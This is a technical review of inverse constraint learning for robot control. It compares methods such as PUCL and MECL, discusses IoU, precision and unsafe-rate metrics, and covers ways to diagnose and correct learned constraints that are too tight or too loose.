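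Avoiding the obstacle doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. In the disk example, the nominal velocity points at the center. If the center is the reference point, the velocity has no component along the surface, and the arm stops at the boundary. *Autonomous Navigation with Convergence Guarantees in Complex Dynamic Environments* (2023) excludes this case from its guarantee of reaching the goal by requiring that no obstacle's center lie on the straight line from start to goal. The obstacles must also be star-shaped, meaning that some point inside each one can be joined to every point on its boundary by a straight line that stays inside the obstacle. In the disk example, moving the reference point off the line from start to goal would let the arm slide past the disk.

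The safety guarantee covers only the learned constraint. After the first round with the disk, the learned boundary is at height 0.15, so an arm could satisfy the learned constraint and still pass through the top 5 cm of the true forbidden zone.

Modulation suits tasks where the designer can directly command the velocity of each state dimension, such as moving the tip of an arm to a target, and where the constraint concerns only the state. It is faster than constrained reinforcement learning and varies less between runs. The simulated cheetah needs constrained reinforcement learning because its controls are joint torques. Tasks with a complicated reward also need it, because modulation does not try to maximize reward. If a modulated path is longer than the demonstration, it fails the filter even if a better path through the true forbidden region exists, and the constraint then stays unchanged.

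### When to stop

Peng and Billard's algorithm and MECL both stop after a preset number of rounds. In MECL, Anwar and colleagues also limit the constraint updates within each round. They stop refitting and train a new policy once the estimated difference between the old policy and the one implied by the new constraint becomes too large.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the loop as running until the policy matches the expert. A user who doesn't know the true constraint can partly check this by counting the trajectories whose reward still exceeds that of the demonstrations by more than the filter's margin. If the count stays at zero for several rounds, the policy has stopped producing new evidence. The comparison must be strict so that exact copies of the expert don't count. The policy's reward must also be close to the expert's, because a badly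 trained policy won't exceed the demonstrations' reward whatever the constraint is.

It also helps to classify a fixed set of points after every round and count how many have switched between safe and unsafe. This count would reveal oscillations like those in the test without a buffer, even when the true constraint is unknown.

The last round isn't necessarily the best, as MECL's rounds 18 and 30 show. Kim and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, at least one round produces a constraint whose policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe. They therefore keep all the constraints and return the one that does best on validation data. If those data are only held-out demonstrations, a constraint that permits everything will pass, so the user should also check whether policies trained under each constraint still earn more reward than the expert.

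Matching the expert more closely can introduce false constraints. Scobee and Sastry add a constraint only if it reduces the mismatch with the demonstrations, measured as a KL divergence, by more than 0.1. When they used a much lower threshold with fewer than 10 demonstrations, the match was very close, but many of the constraints they added were false.

A policy can also match the expert before the learned constraint is complete. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated ant on ten tasks in one maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but doing so violated a constraint hidden from the learner. After one round, the policies matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks, but the method needed more rounds to recover most of the walls.

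## Results on robot reaching, navigation and locomotion

In the ant maze, a policy matched the expert while parts of the learned constraint were still missing. Peng and Billard therefore score the constraint and the policy separately. In most earlier papers on neural constraints, researchers trained a policy under the learned constraint and reported only its reward and violations, which also depend on how well the policy training went.

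### Scoring the constraint and the policy

The experimenters know the true constraint, so they can draw points evenly from the state space and check each one against both the true and the learned constraint. Let $TP$ be the number of points that both forbid, $FP$ the number of feasible points that the learned constraint forbids, and $FN$ the number of infeasible points that it permits. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

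Precision falls when the constraint forbids safe states, recall falls when it permits infeasible ones, and IoU falls in both cases. Any two of them determine the third, because

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1.$$

A learned disk with the same center as the forbidden disk of radius 0.2 m, but a radius of 0.25 m, has a recall of 100%, a precision of 64% and an IoU of 0.64. With a radius of 0.16 m, it has a recall of 64% and a precision of 100%, but the same IoU. The larger disk only makes the arm take a longer detour, while the smaller one lets it pass through the outer 4 cm of the forbidden zone.

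The unsafe rate is the fraction of steps on which the policy breaks the true constraint. Errors in the learned constraint affect it only in places the policy visits, and the policy performs the same task that produced the constraint. A rate of 0.5% could mean one unsafe step in every 200-step trajectory, or 20 unsafe steps in one of 20 such trajectories. The rate also includes violations that aren't caused by errors in the learned constraint. In four 2D mazes, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* gave a planner the true obstacles, and the robot still entered them on up to 6.0% of steps because its controller clipped the corners. A robot that never moves has an unsafe rate of zero, so the rate has to be read together with evidence that the robot does its task.

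IoU scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A cylinder has a fixed size, but the region behind a wall is unbounded, so its score depends on how far the sampling extends. If the true wall is at $x=-3$ and the learned one is at $x=-2.5$, sampling down to $x=-5$ gives an IoU of 0.80, and sampling down to $x=-13$ gives 0.95 for the same error. Peng and Billard don't report the ranges they used.

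The table lists their scored experiments on constraint learning. The first three tasks use the July 2024 threshold-shifting method, and the other four use PUCL.

| Task | True constraint | Demonstrations | Runs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | walls at $x=\pm 6$ | 20 | 5 | MECL |
| Point-Obstacle | a rectangle joined to a circle | 6 | 5 | MECL |
| Ant-Wall | wall at $x=-3$ | 45 | 5 | MECL |
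| 2D reaching | two ellipses | 4 | 10 | MECL, plain classifier, GPUCL |
| 3D reaching | tall cylinders | 10 | 10 | MECL, plain classifier, GPUCL |
| Velocity limit | lower top speed along $x$ and $z$ | 30 | 8 | MECL |
| Half-cheetah | wall at $x=-3$ | 30 | 10 | MECL, plain classifier, GPUCL |

### Point robots and an ant

A point robot moves on a plane in Point-Circle and Point-Obstacle by choosing its speed and turning rate. In Point-Circle, walls cut off the sides of a circular track. In Point-Obstacle, the robot starts near the bottom of the plane and has to reach a target at $(0, 10)$, with the irregular obstacle in between. A known constraint forbids the region left of $x=-1.5$, so the robot has to pass the obstacle on the right. The reward at each step is minus the robot's distance from the target, plus a small bonus near the target, which favors arriving early.

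In both tasks the July method ended with a higher IoU and a lower unsafe rate than MECL, and its results varied less from run to run. Peng and Billard show this in learning curves and do not tabulate final scores. They think MECL's weakness is partly due to constraint forgetting. The constraint their method learned for Point-Obstacle was good enough to train a safe policy, but parts of it were wrong. They attribute these errors to the small number of demonstrations and the limited area they covered, and regard this as a basic difficulty of learning constraints without prior knowledge of their shape.

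Ant-Wall tests whether the method still works on a robot with many joints. The simulated ant has 27 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions, and earns reward for the distance it covers at each step. Both methods did about equally well. The July method had no violations at the end, and Peng and Billard attribute the small gap to the constraint being simple.

The ant's reward also makes this a weak test of the reasoning behind the method. The ant is rewarded for distance in any direction, so it can in principle earn as much by running away from the wall as by running through it. A trajectory behind the wall would then earn more than the expert's only if the ant happens to run better in that direction, or if the expert's return is well below the best safe return. In the second case, a higher return doesn't prove that a trajectory is unsafe.

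These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from positive-unlabeled learning, because the July method also had a policy filter, a memory buffer and a lowered threshold, and MECL had none of them. The settings differed too. The July method's constraint network had six times the learning rate of MECL's in the two point-robot tasks, and MECL used twice the penalty weight in Point-Obstacle and Ant-Wall. Peng and Billard removed only one component to test its effect, the buffer, which mattered in Point-Obstacle but hardly at all in Ant-Wall. They did not isolate the threshold's effect on these tasks by running a plain classifier with the same filter and buffer.

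### Reaching around ellipses and cylinders

The two reaching tasks come from the August paper. The arm starts each attempt at a random position. All four methods trained their policies by constrained reinforcement learning, used networks of the same size and forbade states that scored 0.5 or less.

Peng and Billard found that PUCL did better than MECL on both measures in both tasks, and that PUCL's unsafe rate was close to zero by the end of training. MECL's constraint in the 2D task was less accurate and even forbade some states the expert had visited. In the first version of the paper, Peng and Billard also report that MECL got worse late in the 2D training, and they again attribute this partly to forgetting.

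In the first version, Peng and Billard are also more open about how far PUCL's constraints are from the true ones, reporting an IoU below 0.8 in the 2D task and below 0.6 in the 3D task. They say the demonstrations do not show whether some regions are feasible, so no method could classify those regions reliably. That explanation is sound but incomplete, because the IoU also depends on the distance threshold $d_r$. When they varied $d_r$ in the 3D task, averaging five runs, they found that performance can depend on it "relatively strong[ly]", so a poor value can produce a worse constraint from the same demonstrations.

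A policy can be nearly safe even with an IoU below 0.6, because only the parts of the boundary along the arm's path matter. If the constraint forbids a large safe region behind a cylinder, the arm is unaffected as long as its targets are elsewhere.

The plain classifier is a weak baseline in these tests. It treats every state of the policy as infeasible and keeps the threshold at 0.5, although the July paper had already shown why that is too high for such a classifier. Neither these tests nor the July ones compare PUCL with the July method, so there is no direct test of whether PUCL's selection of states by distance works better than the July method's lowered threshold, which is the main difference between the two.

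### A speed limit

In the velocity task, the method has to learn the user's lower speed limits without knowing that the permitted velocities form a box. Peng and Billard report these results as numbers, averaged over eight runs:

| | PUCL | MECL |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.26 |
| Unsafe rate | 3.47% ± 3.26 | 28.1% ± 19.2 |

The unsafe rates differ by a large margin, 25 percentage points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as in the paper's learning curves, that gap is about 3.6 times its standard error, the uncertainty from having so few runs. The gap in IoU is only about as large as its standard error, so the eight runs don't reliably show that PUCL's constraint was more accurate.

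An IoU of 0.87 is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the possible velocities are forbidden. The user permits 0.48 of the original 0.58 m/s along $x$, 0.19 of 0.58 along $z$, and the full range along $y$. The permitted share of all velocities is therefore

$$\frac{0.48}{0.58} \times \frac{0.19}{0.58} \approx 0.27.$$

If the test points cover the original range evenly, a constraint that forbids every velocity has an IoU of 0.73, only slightly below MECL's average. A constraint that gets the $z$ limit exactly right but misses the $x$ limit entirely has an IoU of 0.92, which is higher than PUCL's. The score alone therefore can't show that PUCL found both limits. The trained policy's speeds are better evidence, because almost all of them were within the true limits along both axes.

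The distance threshold here was 0.01 m/s, less than 1% of the range along each axis. The expert would have to record at least 100,000 different velocities to place every permitted velocity within 0.01 m/s of a demonstrated one, and thirty reaching movements are unlikely to supply that many. The method must therefore have relied on the expert and the policy using similar velocities, and on the network generalizing between the demonstrated ones.

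### The half-cheetah

As in the ant task, the simulated cheetah earns reward for the distance it covers at each step and must not go beyond $x=-3$, but here PUCL's network takes all 18 state dimensions as input.

PUCL had the highest IoU of the four methods and the second-best unsafe rate. Besides Euclidean distance, Peng and Billard tried Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences in each dimension) and Chebyshev distance (the largest single difference). Both worked about as well as Euclidean distance with suitable thresholds.

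PUCL came first on one measure and second on the other, which fits with their earlier rerun of MECL's half-cheetah experiment, where equally accurate constraints led to policies with different rewards. The policy training may explain the difference here too. Another possibility is that the IoU is calculated from evenly sampled states, including many combinations of joint angles and speeds that a running cheetah never reaches. A constraint can classify those states correctly and still be slightly wrong at the wall in the positions the robot actually takes up.

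### Reinforcement learning against modulation

In a separate test, Peng and Billard varied only how PUCL obtains its policy. They ran the 3D reaching task 15 times with constrained reinforcement learning and 15 times with dynamical system modulation, on a desktop computer with a single graphics card.

| Policy | Training time | Unsafe rate | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 13.4 ± 1.7 min | 0.47% ± 0.82 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 47.6% ± 10.0 | 94.2% ± 4.5 |
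| Modulation | 4.7 ± 0.4 min | 0.15% ± 0.56 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 42.1% ± 1.3 | 99.9% ± 0.1 |

The clearest difference is that modulation takes about a third as long as reinforcement learning. The constraints were inaccurate even in the method's own test. Their IoU scores are low almost entirely because of low precision, as more than half of the space that each version forbids is safe.

Modulation's lower unsafe rate is much less certain. The difference of 0.32 percentage points is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Modulation's spread of 0.56 is nearly four times its average of 0.15, which is possible with 15 runs only if nearly all the violations happened in one run. The figures are consistent with 14 runs having no violations and one breaking the constraint on about 2% of its steps. For a designer, this risk differs from a small error in every run because an unlucky initialization could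 produce an arm that regularly enters the forbidden zone.

Peng and Billard attribute the lower violation rate to modulation's guarantee that the arm never enters the region the learned constraint forbids. But the constraint used with modulation also covers more of the truly infeasible points (99.9% versus 94.2%), which could reduce violations under any policy. Separating the two effects would require running both kinds of policy under the same learned constraint.

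### What the experiments leave untested

Peng and Billard used no human demonstrations in the scored tasks. For the July tasks, the two reaching tasks and the velocity limit, they used reinforcement learning agents trained with full knowledge of the true constraint. In the cup task, which has no scores, the demonstrations came from a modulated controller. A trained agent is trained to maximize exactly the reward that the method assumes. A person may keep a wider distance from one cup than from another, hesitate, or care about smoothness as well as path length, any of which can make a safe trajectory look better than the demonstration. Agents and controllers are a common source of demonstrations in this field. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* also used controllers that its researchers had designed around the true safe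 set.

All the scored tasks were simulated. Simulation is reasonable for training, which needs a policy that breaks the constraint, but it leaves out sensor noise, delays and the differences between simulated and real arms. An arm that closely follows the edge of its learned constraint has little room for such errors.

For each task, the runs behind the reaching curves shared one set of demonstrations, as did the runs in the July tests. The shaded bands therefore show how much the results vary with training, but not how much they depend on which demonstrations the expert gave. The second kind of variation could well be larger in the 2D task, which has only four demonstrations. It could be tested by drawing a new set of demonstrations for each run or leaving out one demonstration at a time.

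Peng and Billard also chose the most important settings separately for each task. The distance threshold was 0.12, 0.03, 0.01 and 2.6 in the four PUCL tasks, and the July method's decision threshold was 0.2 or 0.3. They explain how they chose 2.6 but not the other values. If they compared several values by IoU, they used knowledge of the true constraint that a user would lack. The published scores would then depend on having a good threshold, and a user who has to guess should expect lower scores.

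In the final version of the paper, Peng and Billard describe the method's dependence on the threshold and the choice of distance as its main limitation, and they propose learning a suitable distance automatically. In the first version, they gave a different limitation, writing that the learned constraint is "decent but still inaccurate" and that a policy may break the true constraint in some cases.

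### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated either method or included PUCL in a later comparison. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists MECL and many newer algorithms in its summary of the field, but neither PU method. Cho and colleagues' baselines include MECL but no PU method.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) comes closest to testing PUCL's distance rule. One of its baselines, ROCBF, uses nearest neighbors to find states at the edge of the region the demonstrations cover and treats them as unsafe. The paper's own method, which contrasts the expert with a controller that ignores safety, did better than ROCBF in simulated tests with a point robot, a car, a pendulum and a quadrotor. This suggests that distance from the demonstrations is a poor guide on its own. The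 result doesn't carry over directly to PUCL, which labels a state infeasible only if a higher-reward policy also visited it.

Newer IoU scores can't be compared with PUCL's 0.46 in 3D reaching either. In the four mazes, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* reports an average of 0.707 for its own method and 0.425 for ICSDICE, which learns constraints from a fixed set of recordings. In these tests, each method forbids the 15% of grid points that it rates as most dangerous. This fixes the size of the forbidden region, so no method can lose points by forbidding far too much, which is how PUCL lost most of its score.

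The same 2026 work also shows that the half-cheetah task becomes much easier when the designer knows the form of the constraint. If the method only has to find a wall's position along $x$, a single expert trajectory is enough to place it at $-2.98$, very close to the true $-3$. ICSDICE was given the same form and extra recordings from policies that might have been unsafe, but placed the wall at $-1.23$. For an ant with a wall at $-3$, the two estimates were $-2.05$ and $-3.99$, so knowing the form did not guarantee an accurate estimate.

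## Telling whether the fitted constraint is too tight or too loose

In the 3D reaching task, the policies that Peng and Billard trained broke the true constraint on fewer than 1% of steps, although most of the space their constraints forbade was safe. The precision and recall they report also show how large the learned regions were:

$$\frac{\text{predicted size}}{\text{true size}} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN} = \frac{TP/\text{precision}}{TP/\text{recall}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

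With reinforcement learning, the learned forbidden region was $94.2/47.6 \approx 2.0$ times the size of the true one. With modulation, it was $99.9/42.1 \approx 2.4$ times the true size, but the unsafe rate was lower. Forbidding extra space around an obstacle keeps the arm farther from it, so a less accurate constraint can produce a safer policy.

The published IoU scores, 0.46 and 0.42, agree with these figures:

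$$\frac{1}{1/0.476 + 1/0.942 - 1} \approx 0.46, \qquad \frac{1}{1/0.421 + 1/0.999 - 1} \approx 0.42.$$

The size ratios are still approximate, because they are computed from averages over 15 runs. Suppose two runs both have a recall of 94.2%, but one has a precision of 37.6% and the other 57.6%. Their size ratios average 2.07, but the ratio computed from their average precision is 1.98.

Whether a ratio of 2.4 is harmful depends on where the extra volume lies. If it formed an even layer around a tall cylinder with a radius of 5 cm, the radius would grow to 7.7 cm, and many users would accept 2.7 cm of extra clearance. If it formed a single block, it could close off a useful part of the workspace. Even with a ratio of 1, the learned region can be in the wrong place. If only half of it overlaps the true region, precision and recall are both 50% and the IoU is 0.33.

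Overall accuracy, the share of all points classified correctly, can hide these errors because it treats wrongly forbidden and wrongly permitted points alike. If the truly forbidden region fills 5% of the space, a constraint that permits everything is 95% accurate, and so is one that forbids the whole region plus an equal amount of safe space. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.9919 in one comparison, against 0.9423 for a random-sampling baseline, but it also includes maps that distinguish the two errors by color.

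A fitted forbidden region can be larger than the obstacle and still be correct. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that these methods recover every state from which failure is unavoidable. If so, a car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² should have a forbidden stretch of 40 m before a wall. Compared with the wall alone, that correct constraint would look far too tight. As with the cups, this explains little of the excess in 3D reaching, because the arm can stop almost immediately.

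### How each fault shows

The table lists what a designer might observe, the fault it suggests and another possible cause.

| Observation | Suggested fault | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint forbids part of a held-out demonstration | too tight there | the demonstration itself breaks the rule |
| The policy takes detours or earns less than the expert | too tight | poor policy training |
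| The policy can't reach a goal | too tight | the policy gets stuck, as modulation can |
| Trajectories still beat the expert by more than the margin | too loose | the expert is further from optimal than assumed |
| The robot breaks the true rule | too loose | the controller strays from a permitted path |

The maze tests in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* show clear signs of a loose constraint. A planner used constraints from three learning methods in each of four mazes. In all 12 cases, it earned a higher return than with the true obstacles and entered the obstacles more often. In the Zigzag maze, for example, one learned constraint raised the return from −68.3 to −45.6 and the share of unsafe steps from 6% to 23%.

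A constraint that is too loose can also raise the return by too little to notice. In the Disk maze, the planner spent 8% of its steps inside the obstacle under the paper's own learned constraint, but its return was only 0.2 higher than with the true obstacle, which is less than the variation between runs.

The signs of a tight constraint are even less specific. IQ-Learn, one of the methods in those tests, imitates the expert and learns no explicit constraint. In the Wide maze it was unsafe on only 0.1% of steps but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starts, a result that someone could mistake for the effect of an overly tight constraint.

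The same map can be too tight in one place and too loose in another. After the first round in the disk example, the learned forbidden region was too wide on the axis, ending at $|x|=0.34$, but it left the top 5 cm of the disk permitted. The extra width does little harm when the arm crosses over the top, but it would keep the arm from reaching a target on the axis at $x=0.30$, which is 10 cm outside the disk.

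The harm from misclassifying a state depends on whether the policy visits that state, or would visit it if the constraint allowed it. A constraint can therefore be much too tight without lowering the return on the original task. If it permits every demonstrated state, the expert's routes remain available, so a well-trained policy can achieve at least the expert's return from the same starting states.

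### Equal constraints with different rewards

Policy scores can also make one constraint look worse than another when both are equally accurate. This happened in the comparison of MECL with a plain classifier on the half-cheetah. When Peng and Billard reran it, the plain classifier's policy earned less reward, mainly because classifier outputs near 0.5 on states shared with the expert kept raising the penalty weight. Penalizing only states with outputs below 0.2 removed the difference.

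The weight can grow quickly. Anwar and colleagues list a starting value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If each update adds 0.1 times an average cost of 0.5, the weight doubles after 20 updates, even if the policy never enters the forbidden region.

Anwar and colleagues write that they used a very small cost limit because no policy could satisfy a limit of exactly zero, but their list of settings gives 0.0 for every task. Even if 0.0 is a rounded value, a tiny limit would make little difference to a policy with an average cost of 0.5.

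The same problem may affect their test of whether constraints carry over to other robots. The plain classifier and a baseline based on the imitation method GAIL had no violations there, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint. Anwar and colleagues concluded that both baselines had learned constraints that were too tight, but a penalty weight that keeps growing would produce the same pattern. The GAIL baseline had matched MECL on the original robots, where its score entered the reward directly as $\log\zeta$. It failed only in the transfer test, which used the growing penalty weight. Without a direct measure of the constraints, we can't tell which explanation is right.

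The constraint and the policy therefore need separate scores. A direct score of the constraint is not enough by itself, because it counts every infeasible state equally, while Peng and Billard point out that states near the boundary generally matter more. It also helps to separate the policy's violations into those in states the learned constraint permits, which are errors in the constraint, and those in states it forbids, which are failures of the policy to obey it.

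The measured violation rate also depends on whether the test continues after a violation. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ends each trajectory at its first violation and reports the share of steps that were unsafe. A robot that crosses a wall on its 100th step therefore gets a rate of 1%. If the test let it continue behind the wall for another 100 steps, the rate would be about 50%.

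### Checking without the true constraint

A user who doesn't know the true constraint can't calculate the learned constraint's IoU, precision or recall. Four checks can still reveal many of its errors, provided the user first confirms that the policy obeys the learned constraint. Otherwise, the policy's behavior is poor evidence about that constraint.

The simplest check is to leave out one whole demonstration, fit the constraint to the others, and count how many of the omitted states it forbids. Leaving out only single states would keep the states just before and after them in the training data, so the check would almost always pass. If the constraint forbids omitted states, it is too tight along that route, although refitting with the demonstration included may fix this.

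Passing is weaker evidence, especially with few demonstrations. If ten new demonstrations all pass, the constraint could still block about a quarter of similar ones, at 95% confidence. With four, it could block about half. This check can't detect a loose constraint, or a tight one where the expert never goes.

The second check compares the policy's return with the expert's from the same starting points. If the policy's return is higher by more than the expert's possible suboptimality can explain, the constraint is too loose somewhere along the policy's path. If the policy's return is lower and the constraint permits the expert's whole trajectory, the policy could have followed that trajectory, so the problem is in the policy training.

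The policy can match the expert's return even when the constraint is wrong. In the disk example, the expert travels 2.6 m although a safe path of 2.04 m exists. A constraint that forbids everything except the expert's route would be too tight, but the policy would match the expert exactly. The returns can also match when the constraint is too loose, if entering the unsafe region brings no extra reward, as with the vase beside the arm's straight path.

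Third, the user can fit the constraint several times with the same demonstrations and settings but different random starting weights, then classify a fixed grid of points with each fit. Where the fits disagree, the data don't determine the classification firmly enough for the network to reproduce it. Liu and colleagues describe a related technique that samples many versions of one network by randomly switching off some of its units (dropout).

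Several fits can agree and all be wrong in the same way. Peng and Billard's 15 modulation runs had an average precision of 42.1% with a spread of only 1.3 points, so they consistently forbade far too much. Changing the random seed doesn't test the distance threshold or the choice of demonstrations, so those are worth varying too.

Finally, the expert can review the states that the fits classify differently. For the cups, the user could place the simulated arm at each of these positions and ask the expert whether it is acceptable. The review should also include some states that all the fits classify the same way, to catch errors they share.

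A random sample of forbidden points gives an estimate of precision. If the expert judges 26 of 50 such points to be safe, precision is about 48%, give or take 14 percentage points. Recall is much harder to estimate from a random sample of permitted points. If the true infeasible region fills 5% of the workspace and the constraint has the same precision and recall as in the reinforcement learning runs, only about one permitted point in 300 is infeasible, so a random sample of 50 will probably contain none. Choosing permitted points near the boundary and along the policy's path is more useful.

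Expert review works only if a person can judge a state by looking at it. That is realistic for the position of an arm's tip, but not for an arbitrary combination of the cheetah's 18 positions, angles and velocities. An expert may also judge a still image differently from a moving robot, especially if the real rule depends on speed.

### Undecided states and tuning errors

Peng and Billard attribute the remaining errors to regions where the demonstrations don't determine whether a state is safe. In these regions, one constraint can forbid a state and another permit it, even though both are consistent with every demonstration and account for every higher-reward trajectory.

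In the disk example, the point at $x=-0.3$ on the axis is safe, but the expert turns off the axis before reaching it, and every policy path that crosses it also crosses the disk. The demonstrations therefore fit equally well whether the forbidden region starts before or after this point. A demonstration that passes through the point would resolve the ambiguity, but more training alone would not.

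These regions can be large. Ten demonstrations, each 1 m long, pass within 3 cm of only about 3% of a workspace that measures 1 m on each side. The higher-reward trajectories provide some evidence about the rest, but the classifier has to extrapolate over most of it.

The settings determine how the method classifies an undecided state. If the boundary falls halfway between the infeasible examples and the demonstrations, a distance threshold of 0.12 forbids the point at $x=-0.3$, while 0.25 permits it. The July method depends similarly on its decision threshold. For Point-Obstacle, Peng and Billard draw two boundaries from the same trained network, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. The threshold alone determines whether the space between them is forbidden. A low IoU therefore doesn't show that a method has extracted all the information in the demonstrations.

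Other errors contradict the available data. A constraint may forbid a state that the expert visited, as MECL's did in 2D reaching, or permit every state on a trajectory whose return proves that it is unsafe. Missing coverage can't explain these errors, so the cause must be in the training, the settings or the form of the constraint function.

To tell these causes apart, a user can look for such contradictions and then refit with several thresholds on the same demonstrations. If a state changes class while every fit remains consistent with the demonstrations, they don't determine its class, and its label depends on the chosen threshold. The demonstrations may also fail to determine the class of a state that never changes, because all the fits may extrapolate in the same way.

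## Correcting a constraint that is too tight or too loose

Changing a setting and refitting the same data is much cheaper than collecting new evidence, so it makes sense to try that first.

### Which way each setting moves the boundary

The table shows what happens when the designer raises each setting. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

| Setting | Effect of raising it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
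| Distance threshold $d_r$ (two-step method) | looser | fewer policy states count as infeasible |
| Number of neighbors $k$ (two-step method) | tighter | the average includes more distant neighbors, so more states exceed $d_r$ |
| Decision threshold $d$ (both methods) | tighter | the constraint also forbids states with higher scores |
| Filter margin $\delta$, positive returns | looser | fewer trajectories count as evidence |
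| Filter margin $\delta$ as printed, negative returns | tighter | longer and possibly safe paths also pass the filter |

The last two rows differ because of the sign problem in the printed filter. A margin $\varepsilon$ in the units of the reward avoids this problem, so raising $\varepsilon$ always loosens the constraint.

The decision threshold is the easiest setting to change because the network doesn't need retraining. But changing it can remove all errors only if the network scores every infeasible state lower than every feasible one. In the two-step method, the threshold may also have little effect. The labeled classes rarely overlap, so long training tends to push most scores close to 0 or 1, and the boundaries for thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 end up close together.

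Changing $d_r$ changes the training labels, so the model must be refit. Peng and Billard describe $d_r$ as the user's belief about the size of the infeasible region, but it only partly controls that size. In the disk example, if the boundary falls halfway between the two sets of labels, raising $d_r$ toward 0.30 shrinks the constraint no further than $|x|=0.25$. At 0.30 the method finds no infeasible states, so no value of $d_r$ gives the true width of 0.20.

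After changing the threshold $d_r$, the designer should restart from the first round with an empty memory buffer. Otherwise, a higher threshold has little effect because the buffer still holds the states that the method selected under the old one. A lower threshold may miss states that it should newly select, because they may lie on early trajectories that the method did not store and the current policy may no longer visit them.

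Peng and Billard plotted the unsafe rate and the IoU for different thresholds in the 3D reaching test that showed a fairly strong dependence on $d_r$, but did not give the values in the text. At their chosen threshold of 0.03, the constraint forbade a volume about twice the true one. A somewhat higher threshold might therefore raise the IoU, at the risk of more unsafe steps.

A user who doesn't know the true constraint can't draw such curves, but can refit with several values and reject any that fail the held-out and return checks. If more than one value passes both checks, which may happen, the user needs new evidence to choose between them.

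### Choosing the next demonstration

Changing a setting usually moves the whole boundary in one direction, so it can't fix a constraint that is too tight in one place and too loose in another. New demonstrations can fix both errors if the expert passes through the wrongly forbidden places and has to go around the wrongly permitted ones.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* automates the choice of tasks. The method represents the unknown constraint as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. To fit the Gaussian process, the method checks at each demonstrated state whether the expert's path could be locally optimal without the unknown constraint. If not, the state must lie on the constraint's boundary, and a second calculation estimates which way the boundary faces there.

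The method then repeats four steps:

1. Draw several functions from the Gaussian process, each a plausible version of the constraint.
2. On the boundary of each function, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the best safe path between them is likely to touch the boundary near that point.
4. Collect the demonstration and refit.

The right start and goal for a demonstration depend on the shape of the forbidden region. If the region bulges outward, like the side of a cup, they should lie on either side of the bulge, so that the expert's path has to bend around it. The method finds them by stepping slightly into the region and searching parallel to its surface until it reaches safe space on both sides. If the surface curves inward, the method searches perpendicular to it instead. The shape isn't known in advance, so the learner requests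 a demonstration of each kind.

Each start and goal must be safe according to the sampled function, but the required probability of safety under the Gaussian process as a whole is only 55%, or 30% for some starts. Some requests could therefore place the robot inside the forbidden region, and a real expert would have to refuse them. The printed formula for the probability of safety also has the wrong sign, so it gives the probability that the point is unsafe.

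The researchers compared this approach with choosing starts and goals at random in nine simulated combinations of robot and constraint. Active selection was more accurate in all nine. The constraints learned with it misclassified 0% to 2.4% of test points, compared with 0.9% to 5.8% for random selection. One of the largest relative gains was for a wheeled robot with a complicated obstacle, where the error fell from 5.1% to 0.4%. For a point robot and a rectangle, it fell only from 3.1% to 2.4%. The researchers also tested a seven-joint arm, in simulation and on hardware. Their maps of the arm's constraint show fewer errors with active selection, but they give no accuracy figures because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

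In simulation, the demonstrations were locally optimal because a computer generated them by solving the expert's problem with the true constraint. The method also needs a known model of the robot. A designer using a PU method could still use the idea by fitting several networks with different starting weights, finding where their boundaries differ most, and requesting a task whose best route crosses that place. The published tests don't cover this combination.

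### Deciding whether there are enough demonstrations

Active selection determines which demonstration to collect next, but not when to stop. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, base the decision to stop on a confidence level $\lambda$ and a target return, both set by the user. Their method aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$.

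A network compares each new trajectory with every demonstration and adds up fractional counts of evidence that the trajectory is feasible or infeasible. These counts define a beta distribution over the probability that the trajectory is safe. The method uses a cautiously low estimate, which the true probability exceeds with confidence $\lambda$, instead of the distribution's average.

Suppose all the evidence favors feasibility and $\lambda$ is 90%. With 4 counts, the distribution is Beta(5, 1), and the cautious value is its 10th percentile, $0.1^{1/5} \approx 0.63$. With 19 counts, the value rises to $0.1^{1/20} \approx 0.89$. More evidence of the same kind therefore loosens the constraint without lowering the confidence level $\lambda$.

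To test whether the demonstrations suffice, the user trains a policy under the constraint for the chosen $\lambda$ and checks whether it reaches the target return. If the policy falls short, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence.

Subramanian and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-legged walker with $\lambda$ at 80%. With 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, the share of trajectories that broke the rule fell below 20%, and more demonstrations gave a higher return. Raising the target return from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the minimum number of demonstrations. In a separate test with 150 demonstrations, raising $\lambda$ from 30% to 90% reduced both the violations and the reward. Extra demonstrations had a similar effect in three other simulated tasks. In a fifth task, where a cart balancing a pole earns more reward on the forbidden side, the violation rate stayed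 high.

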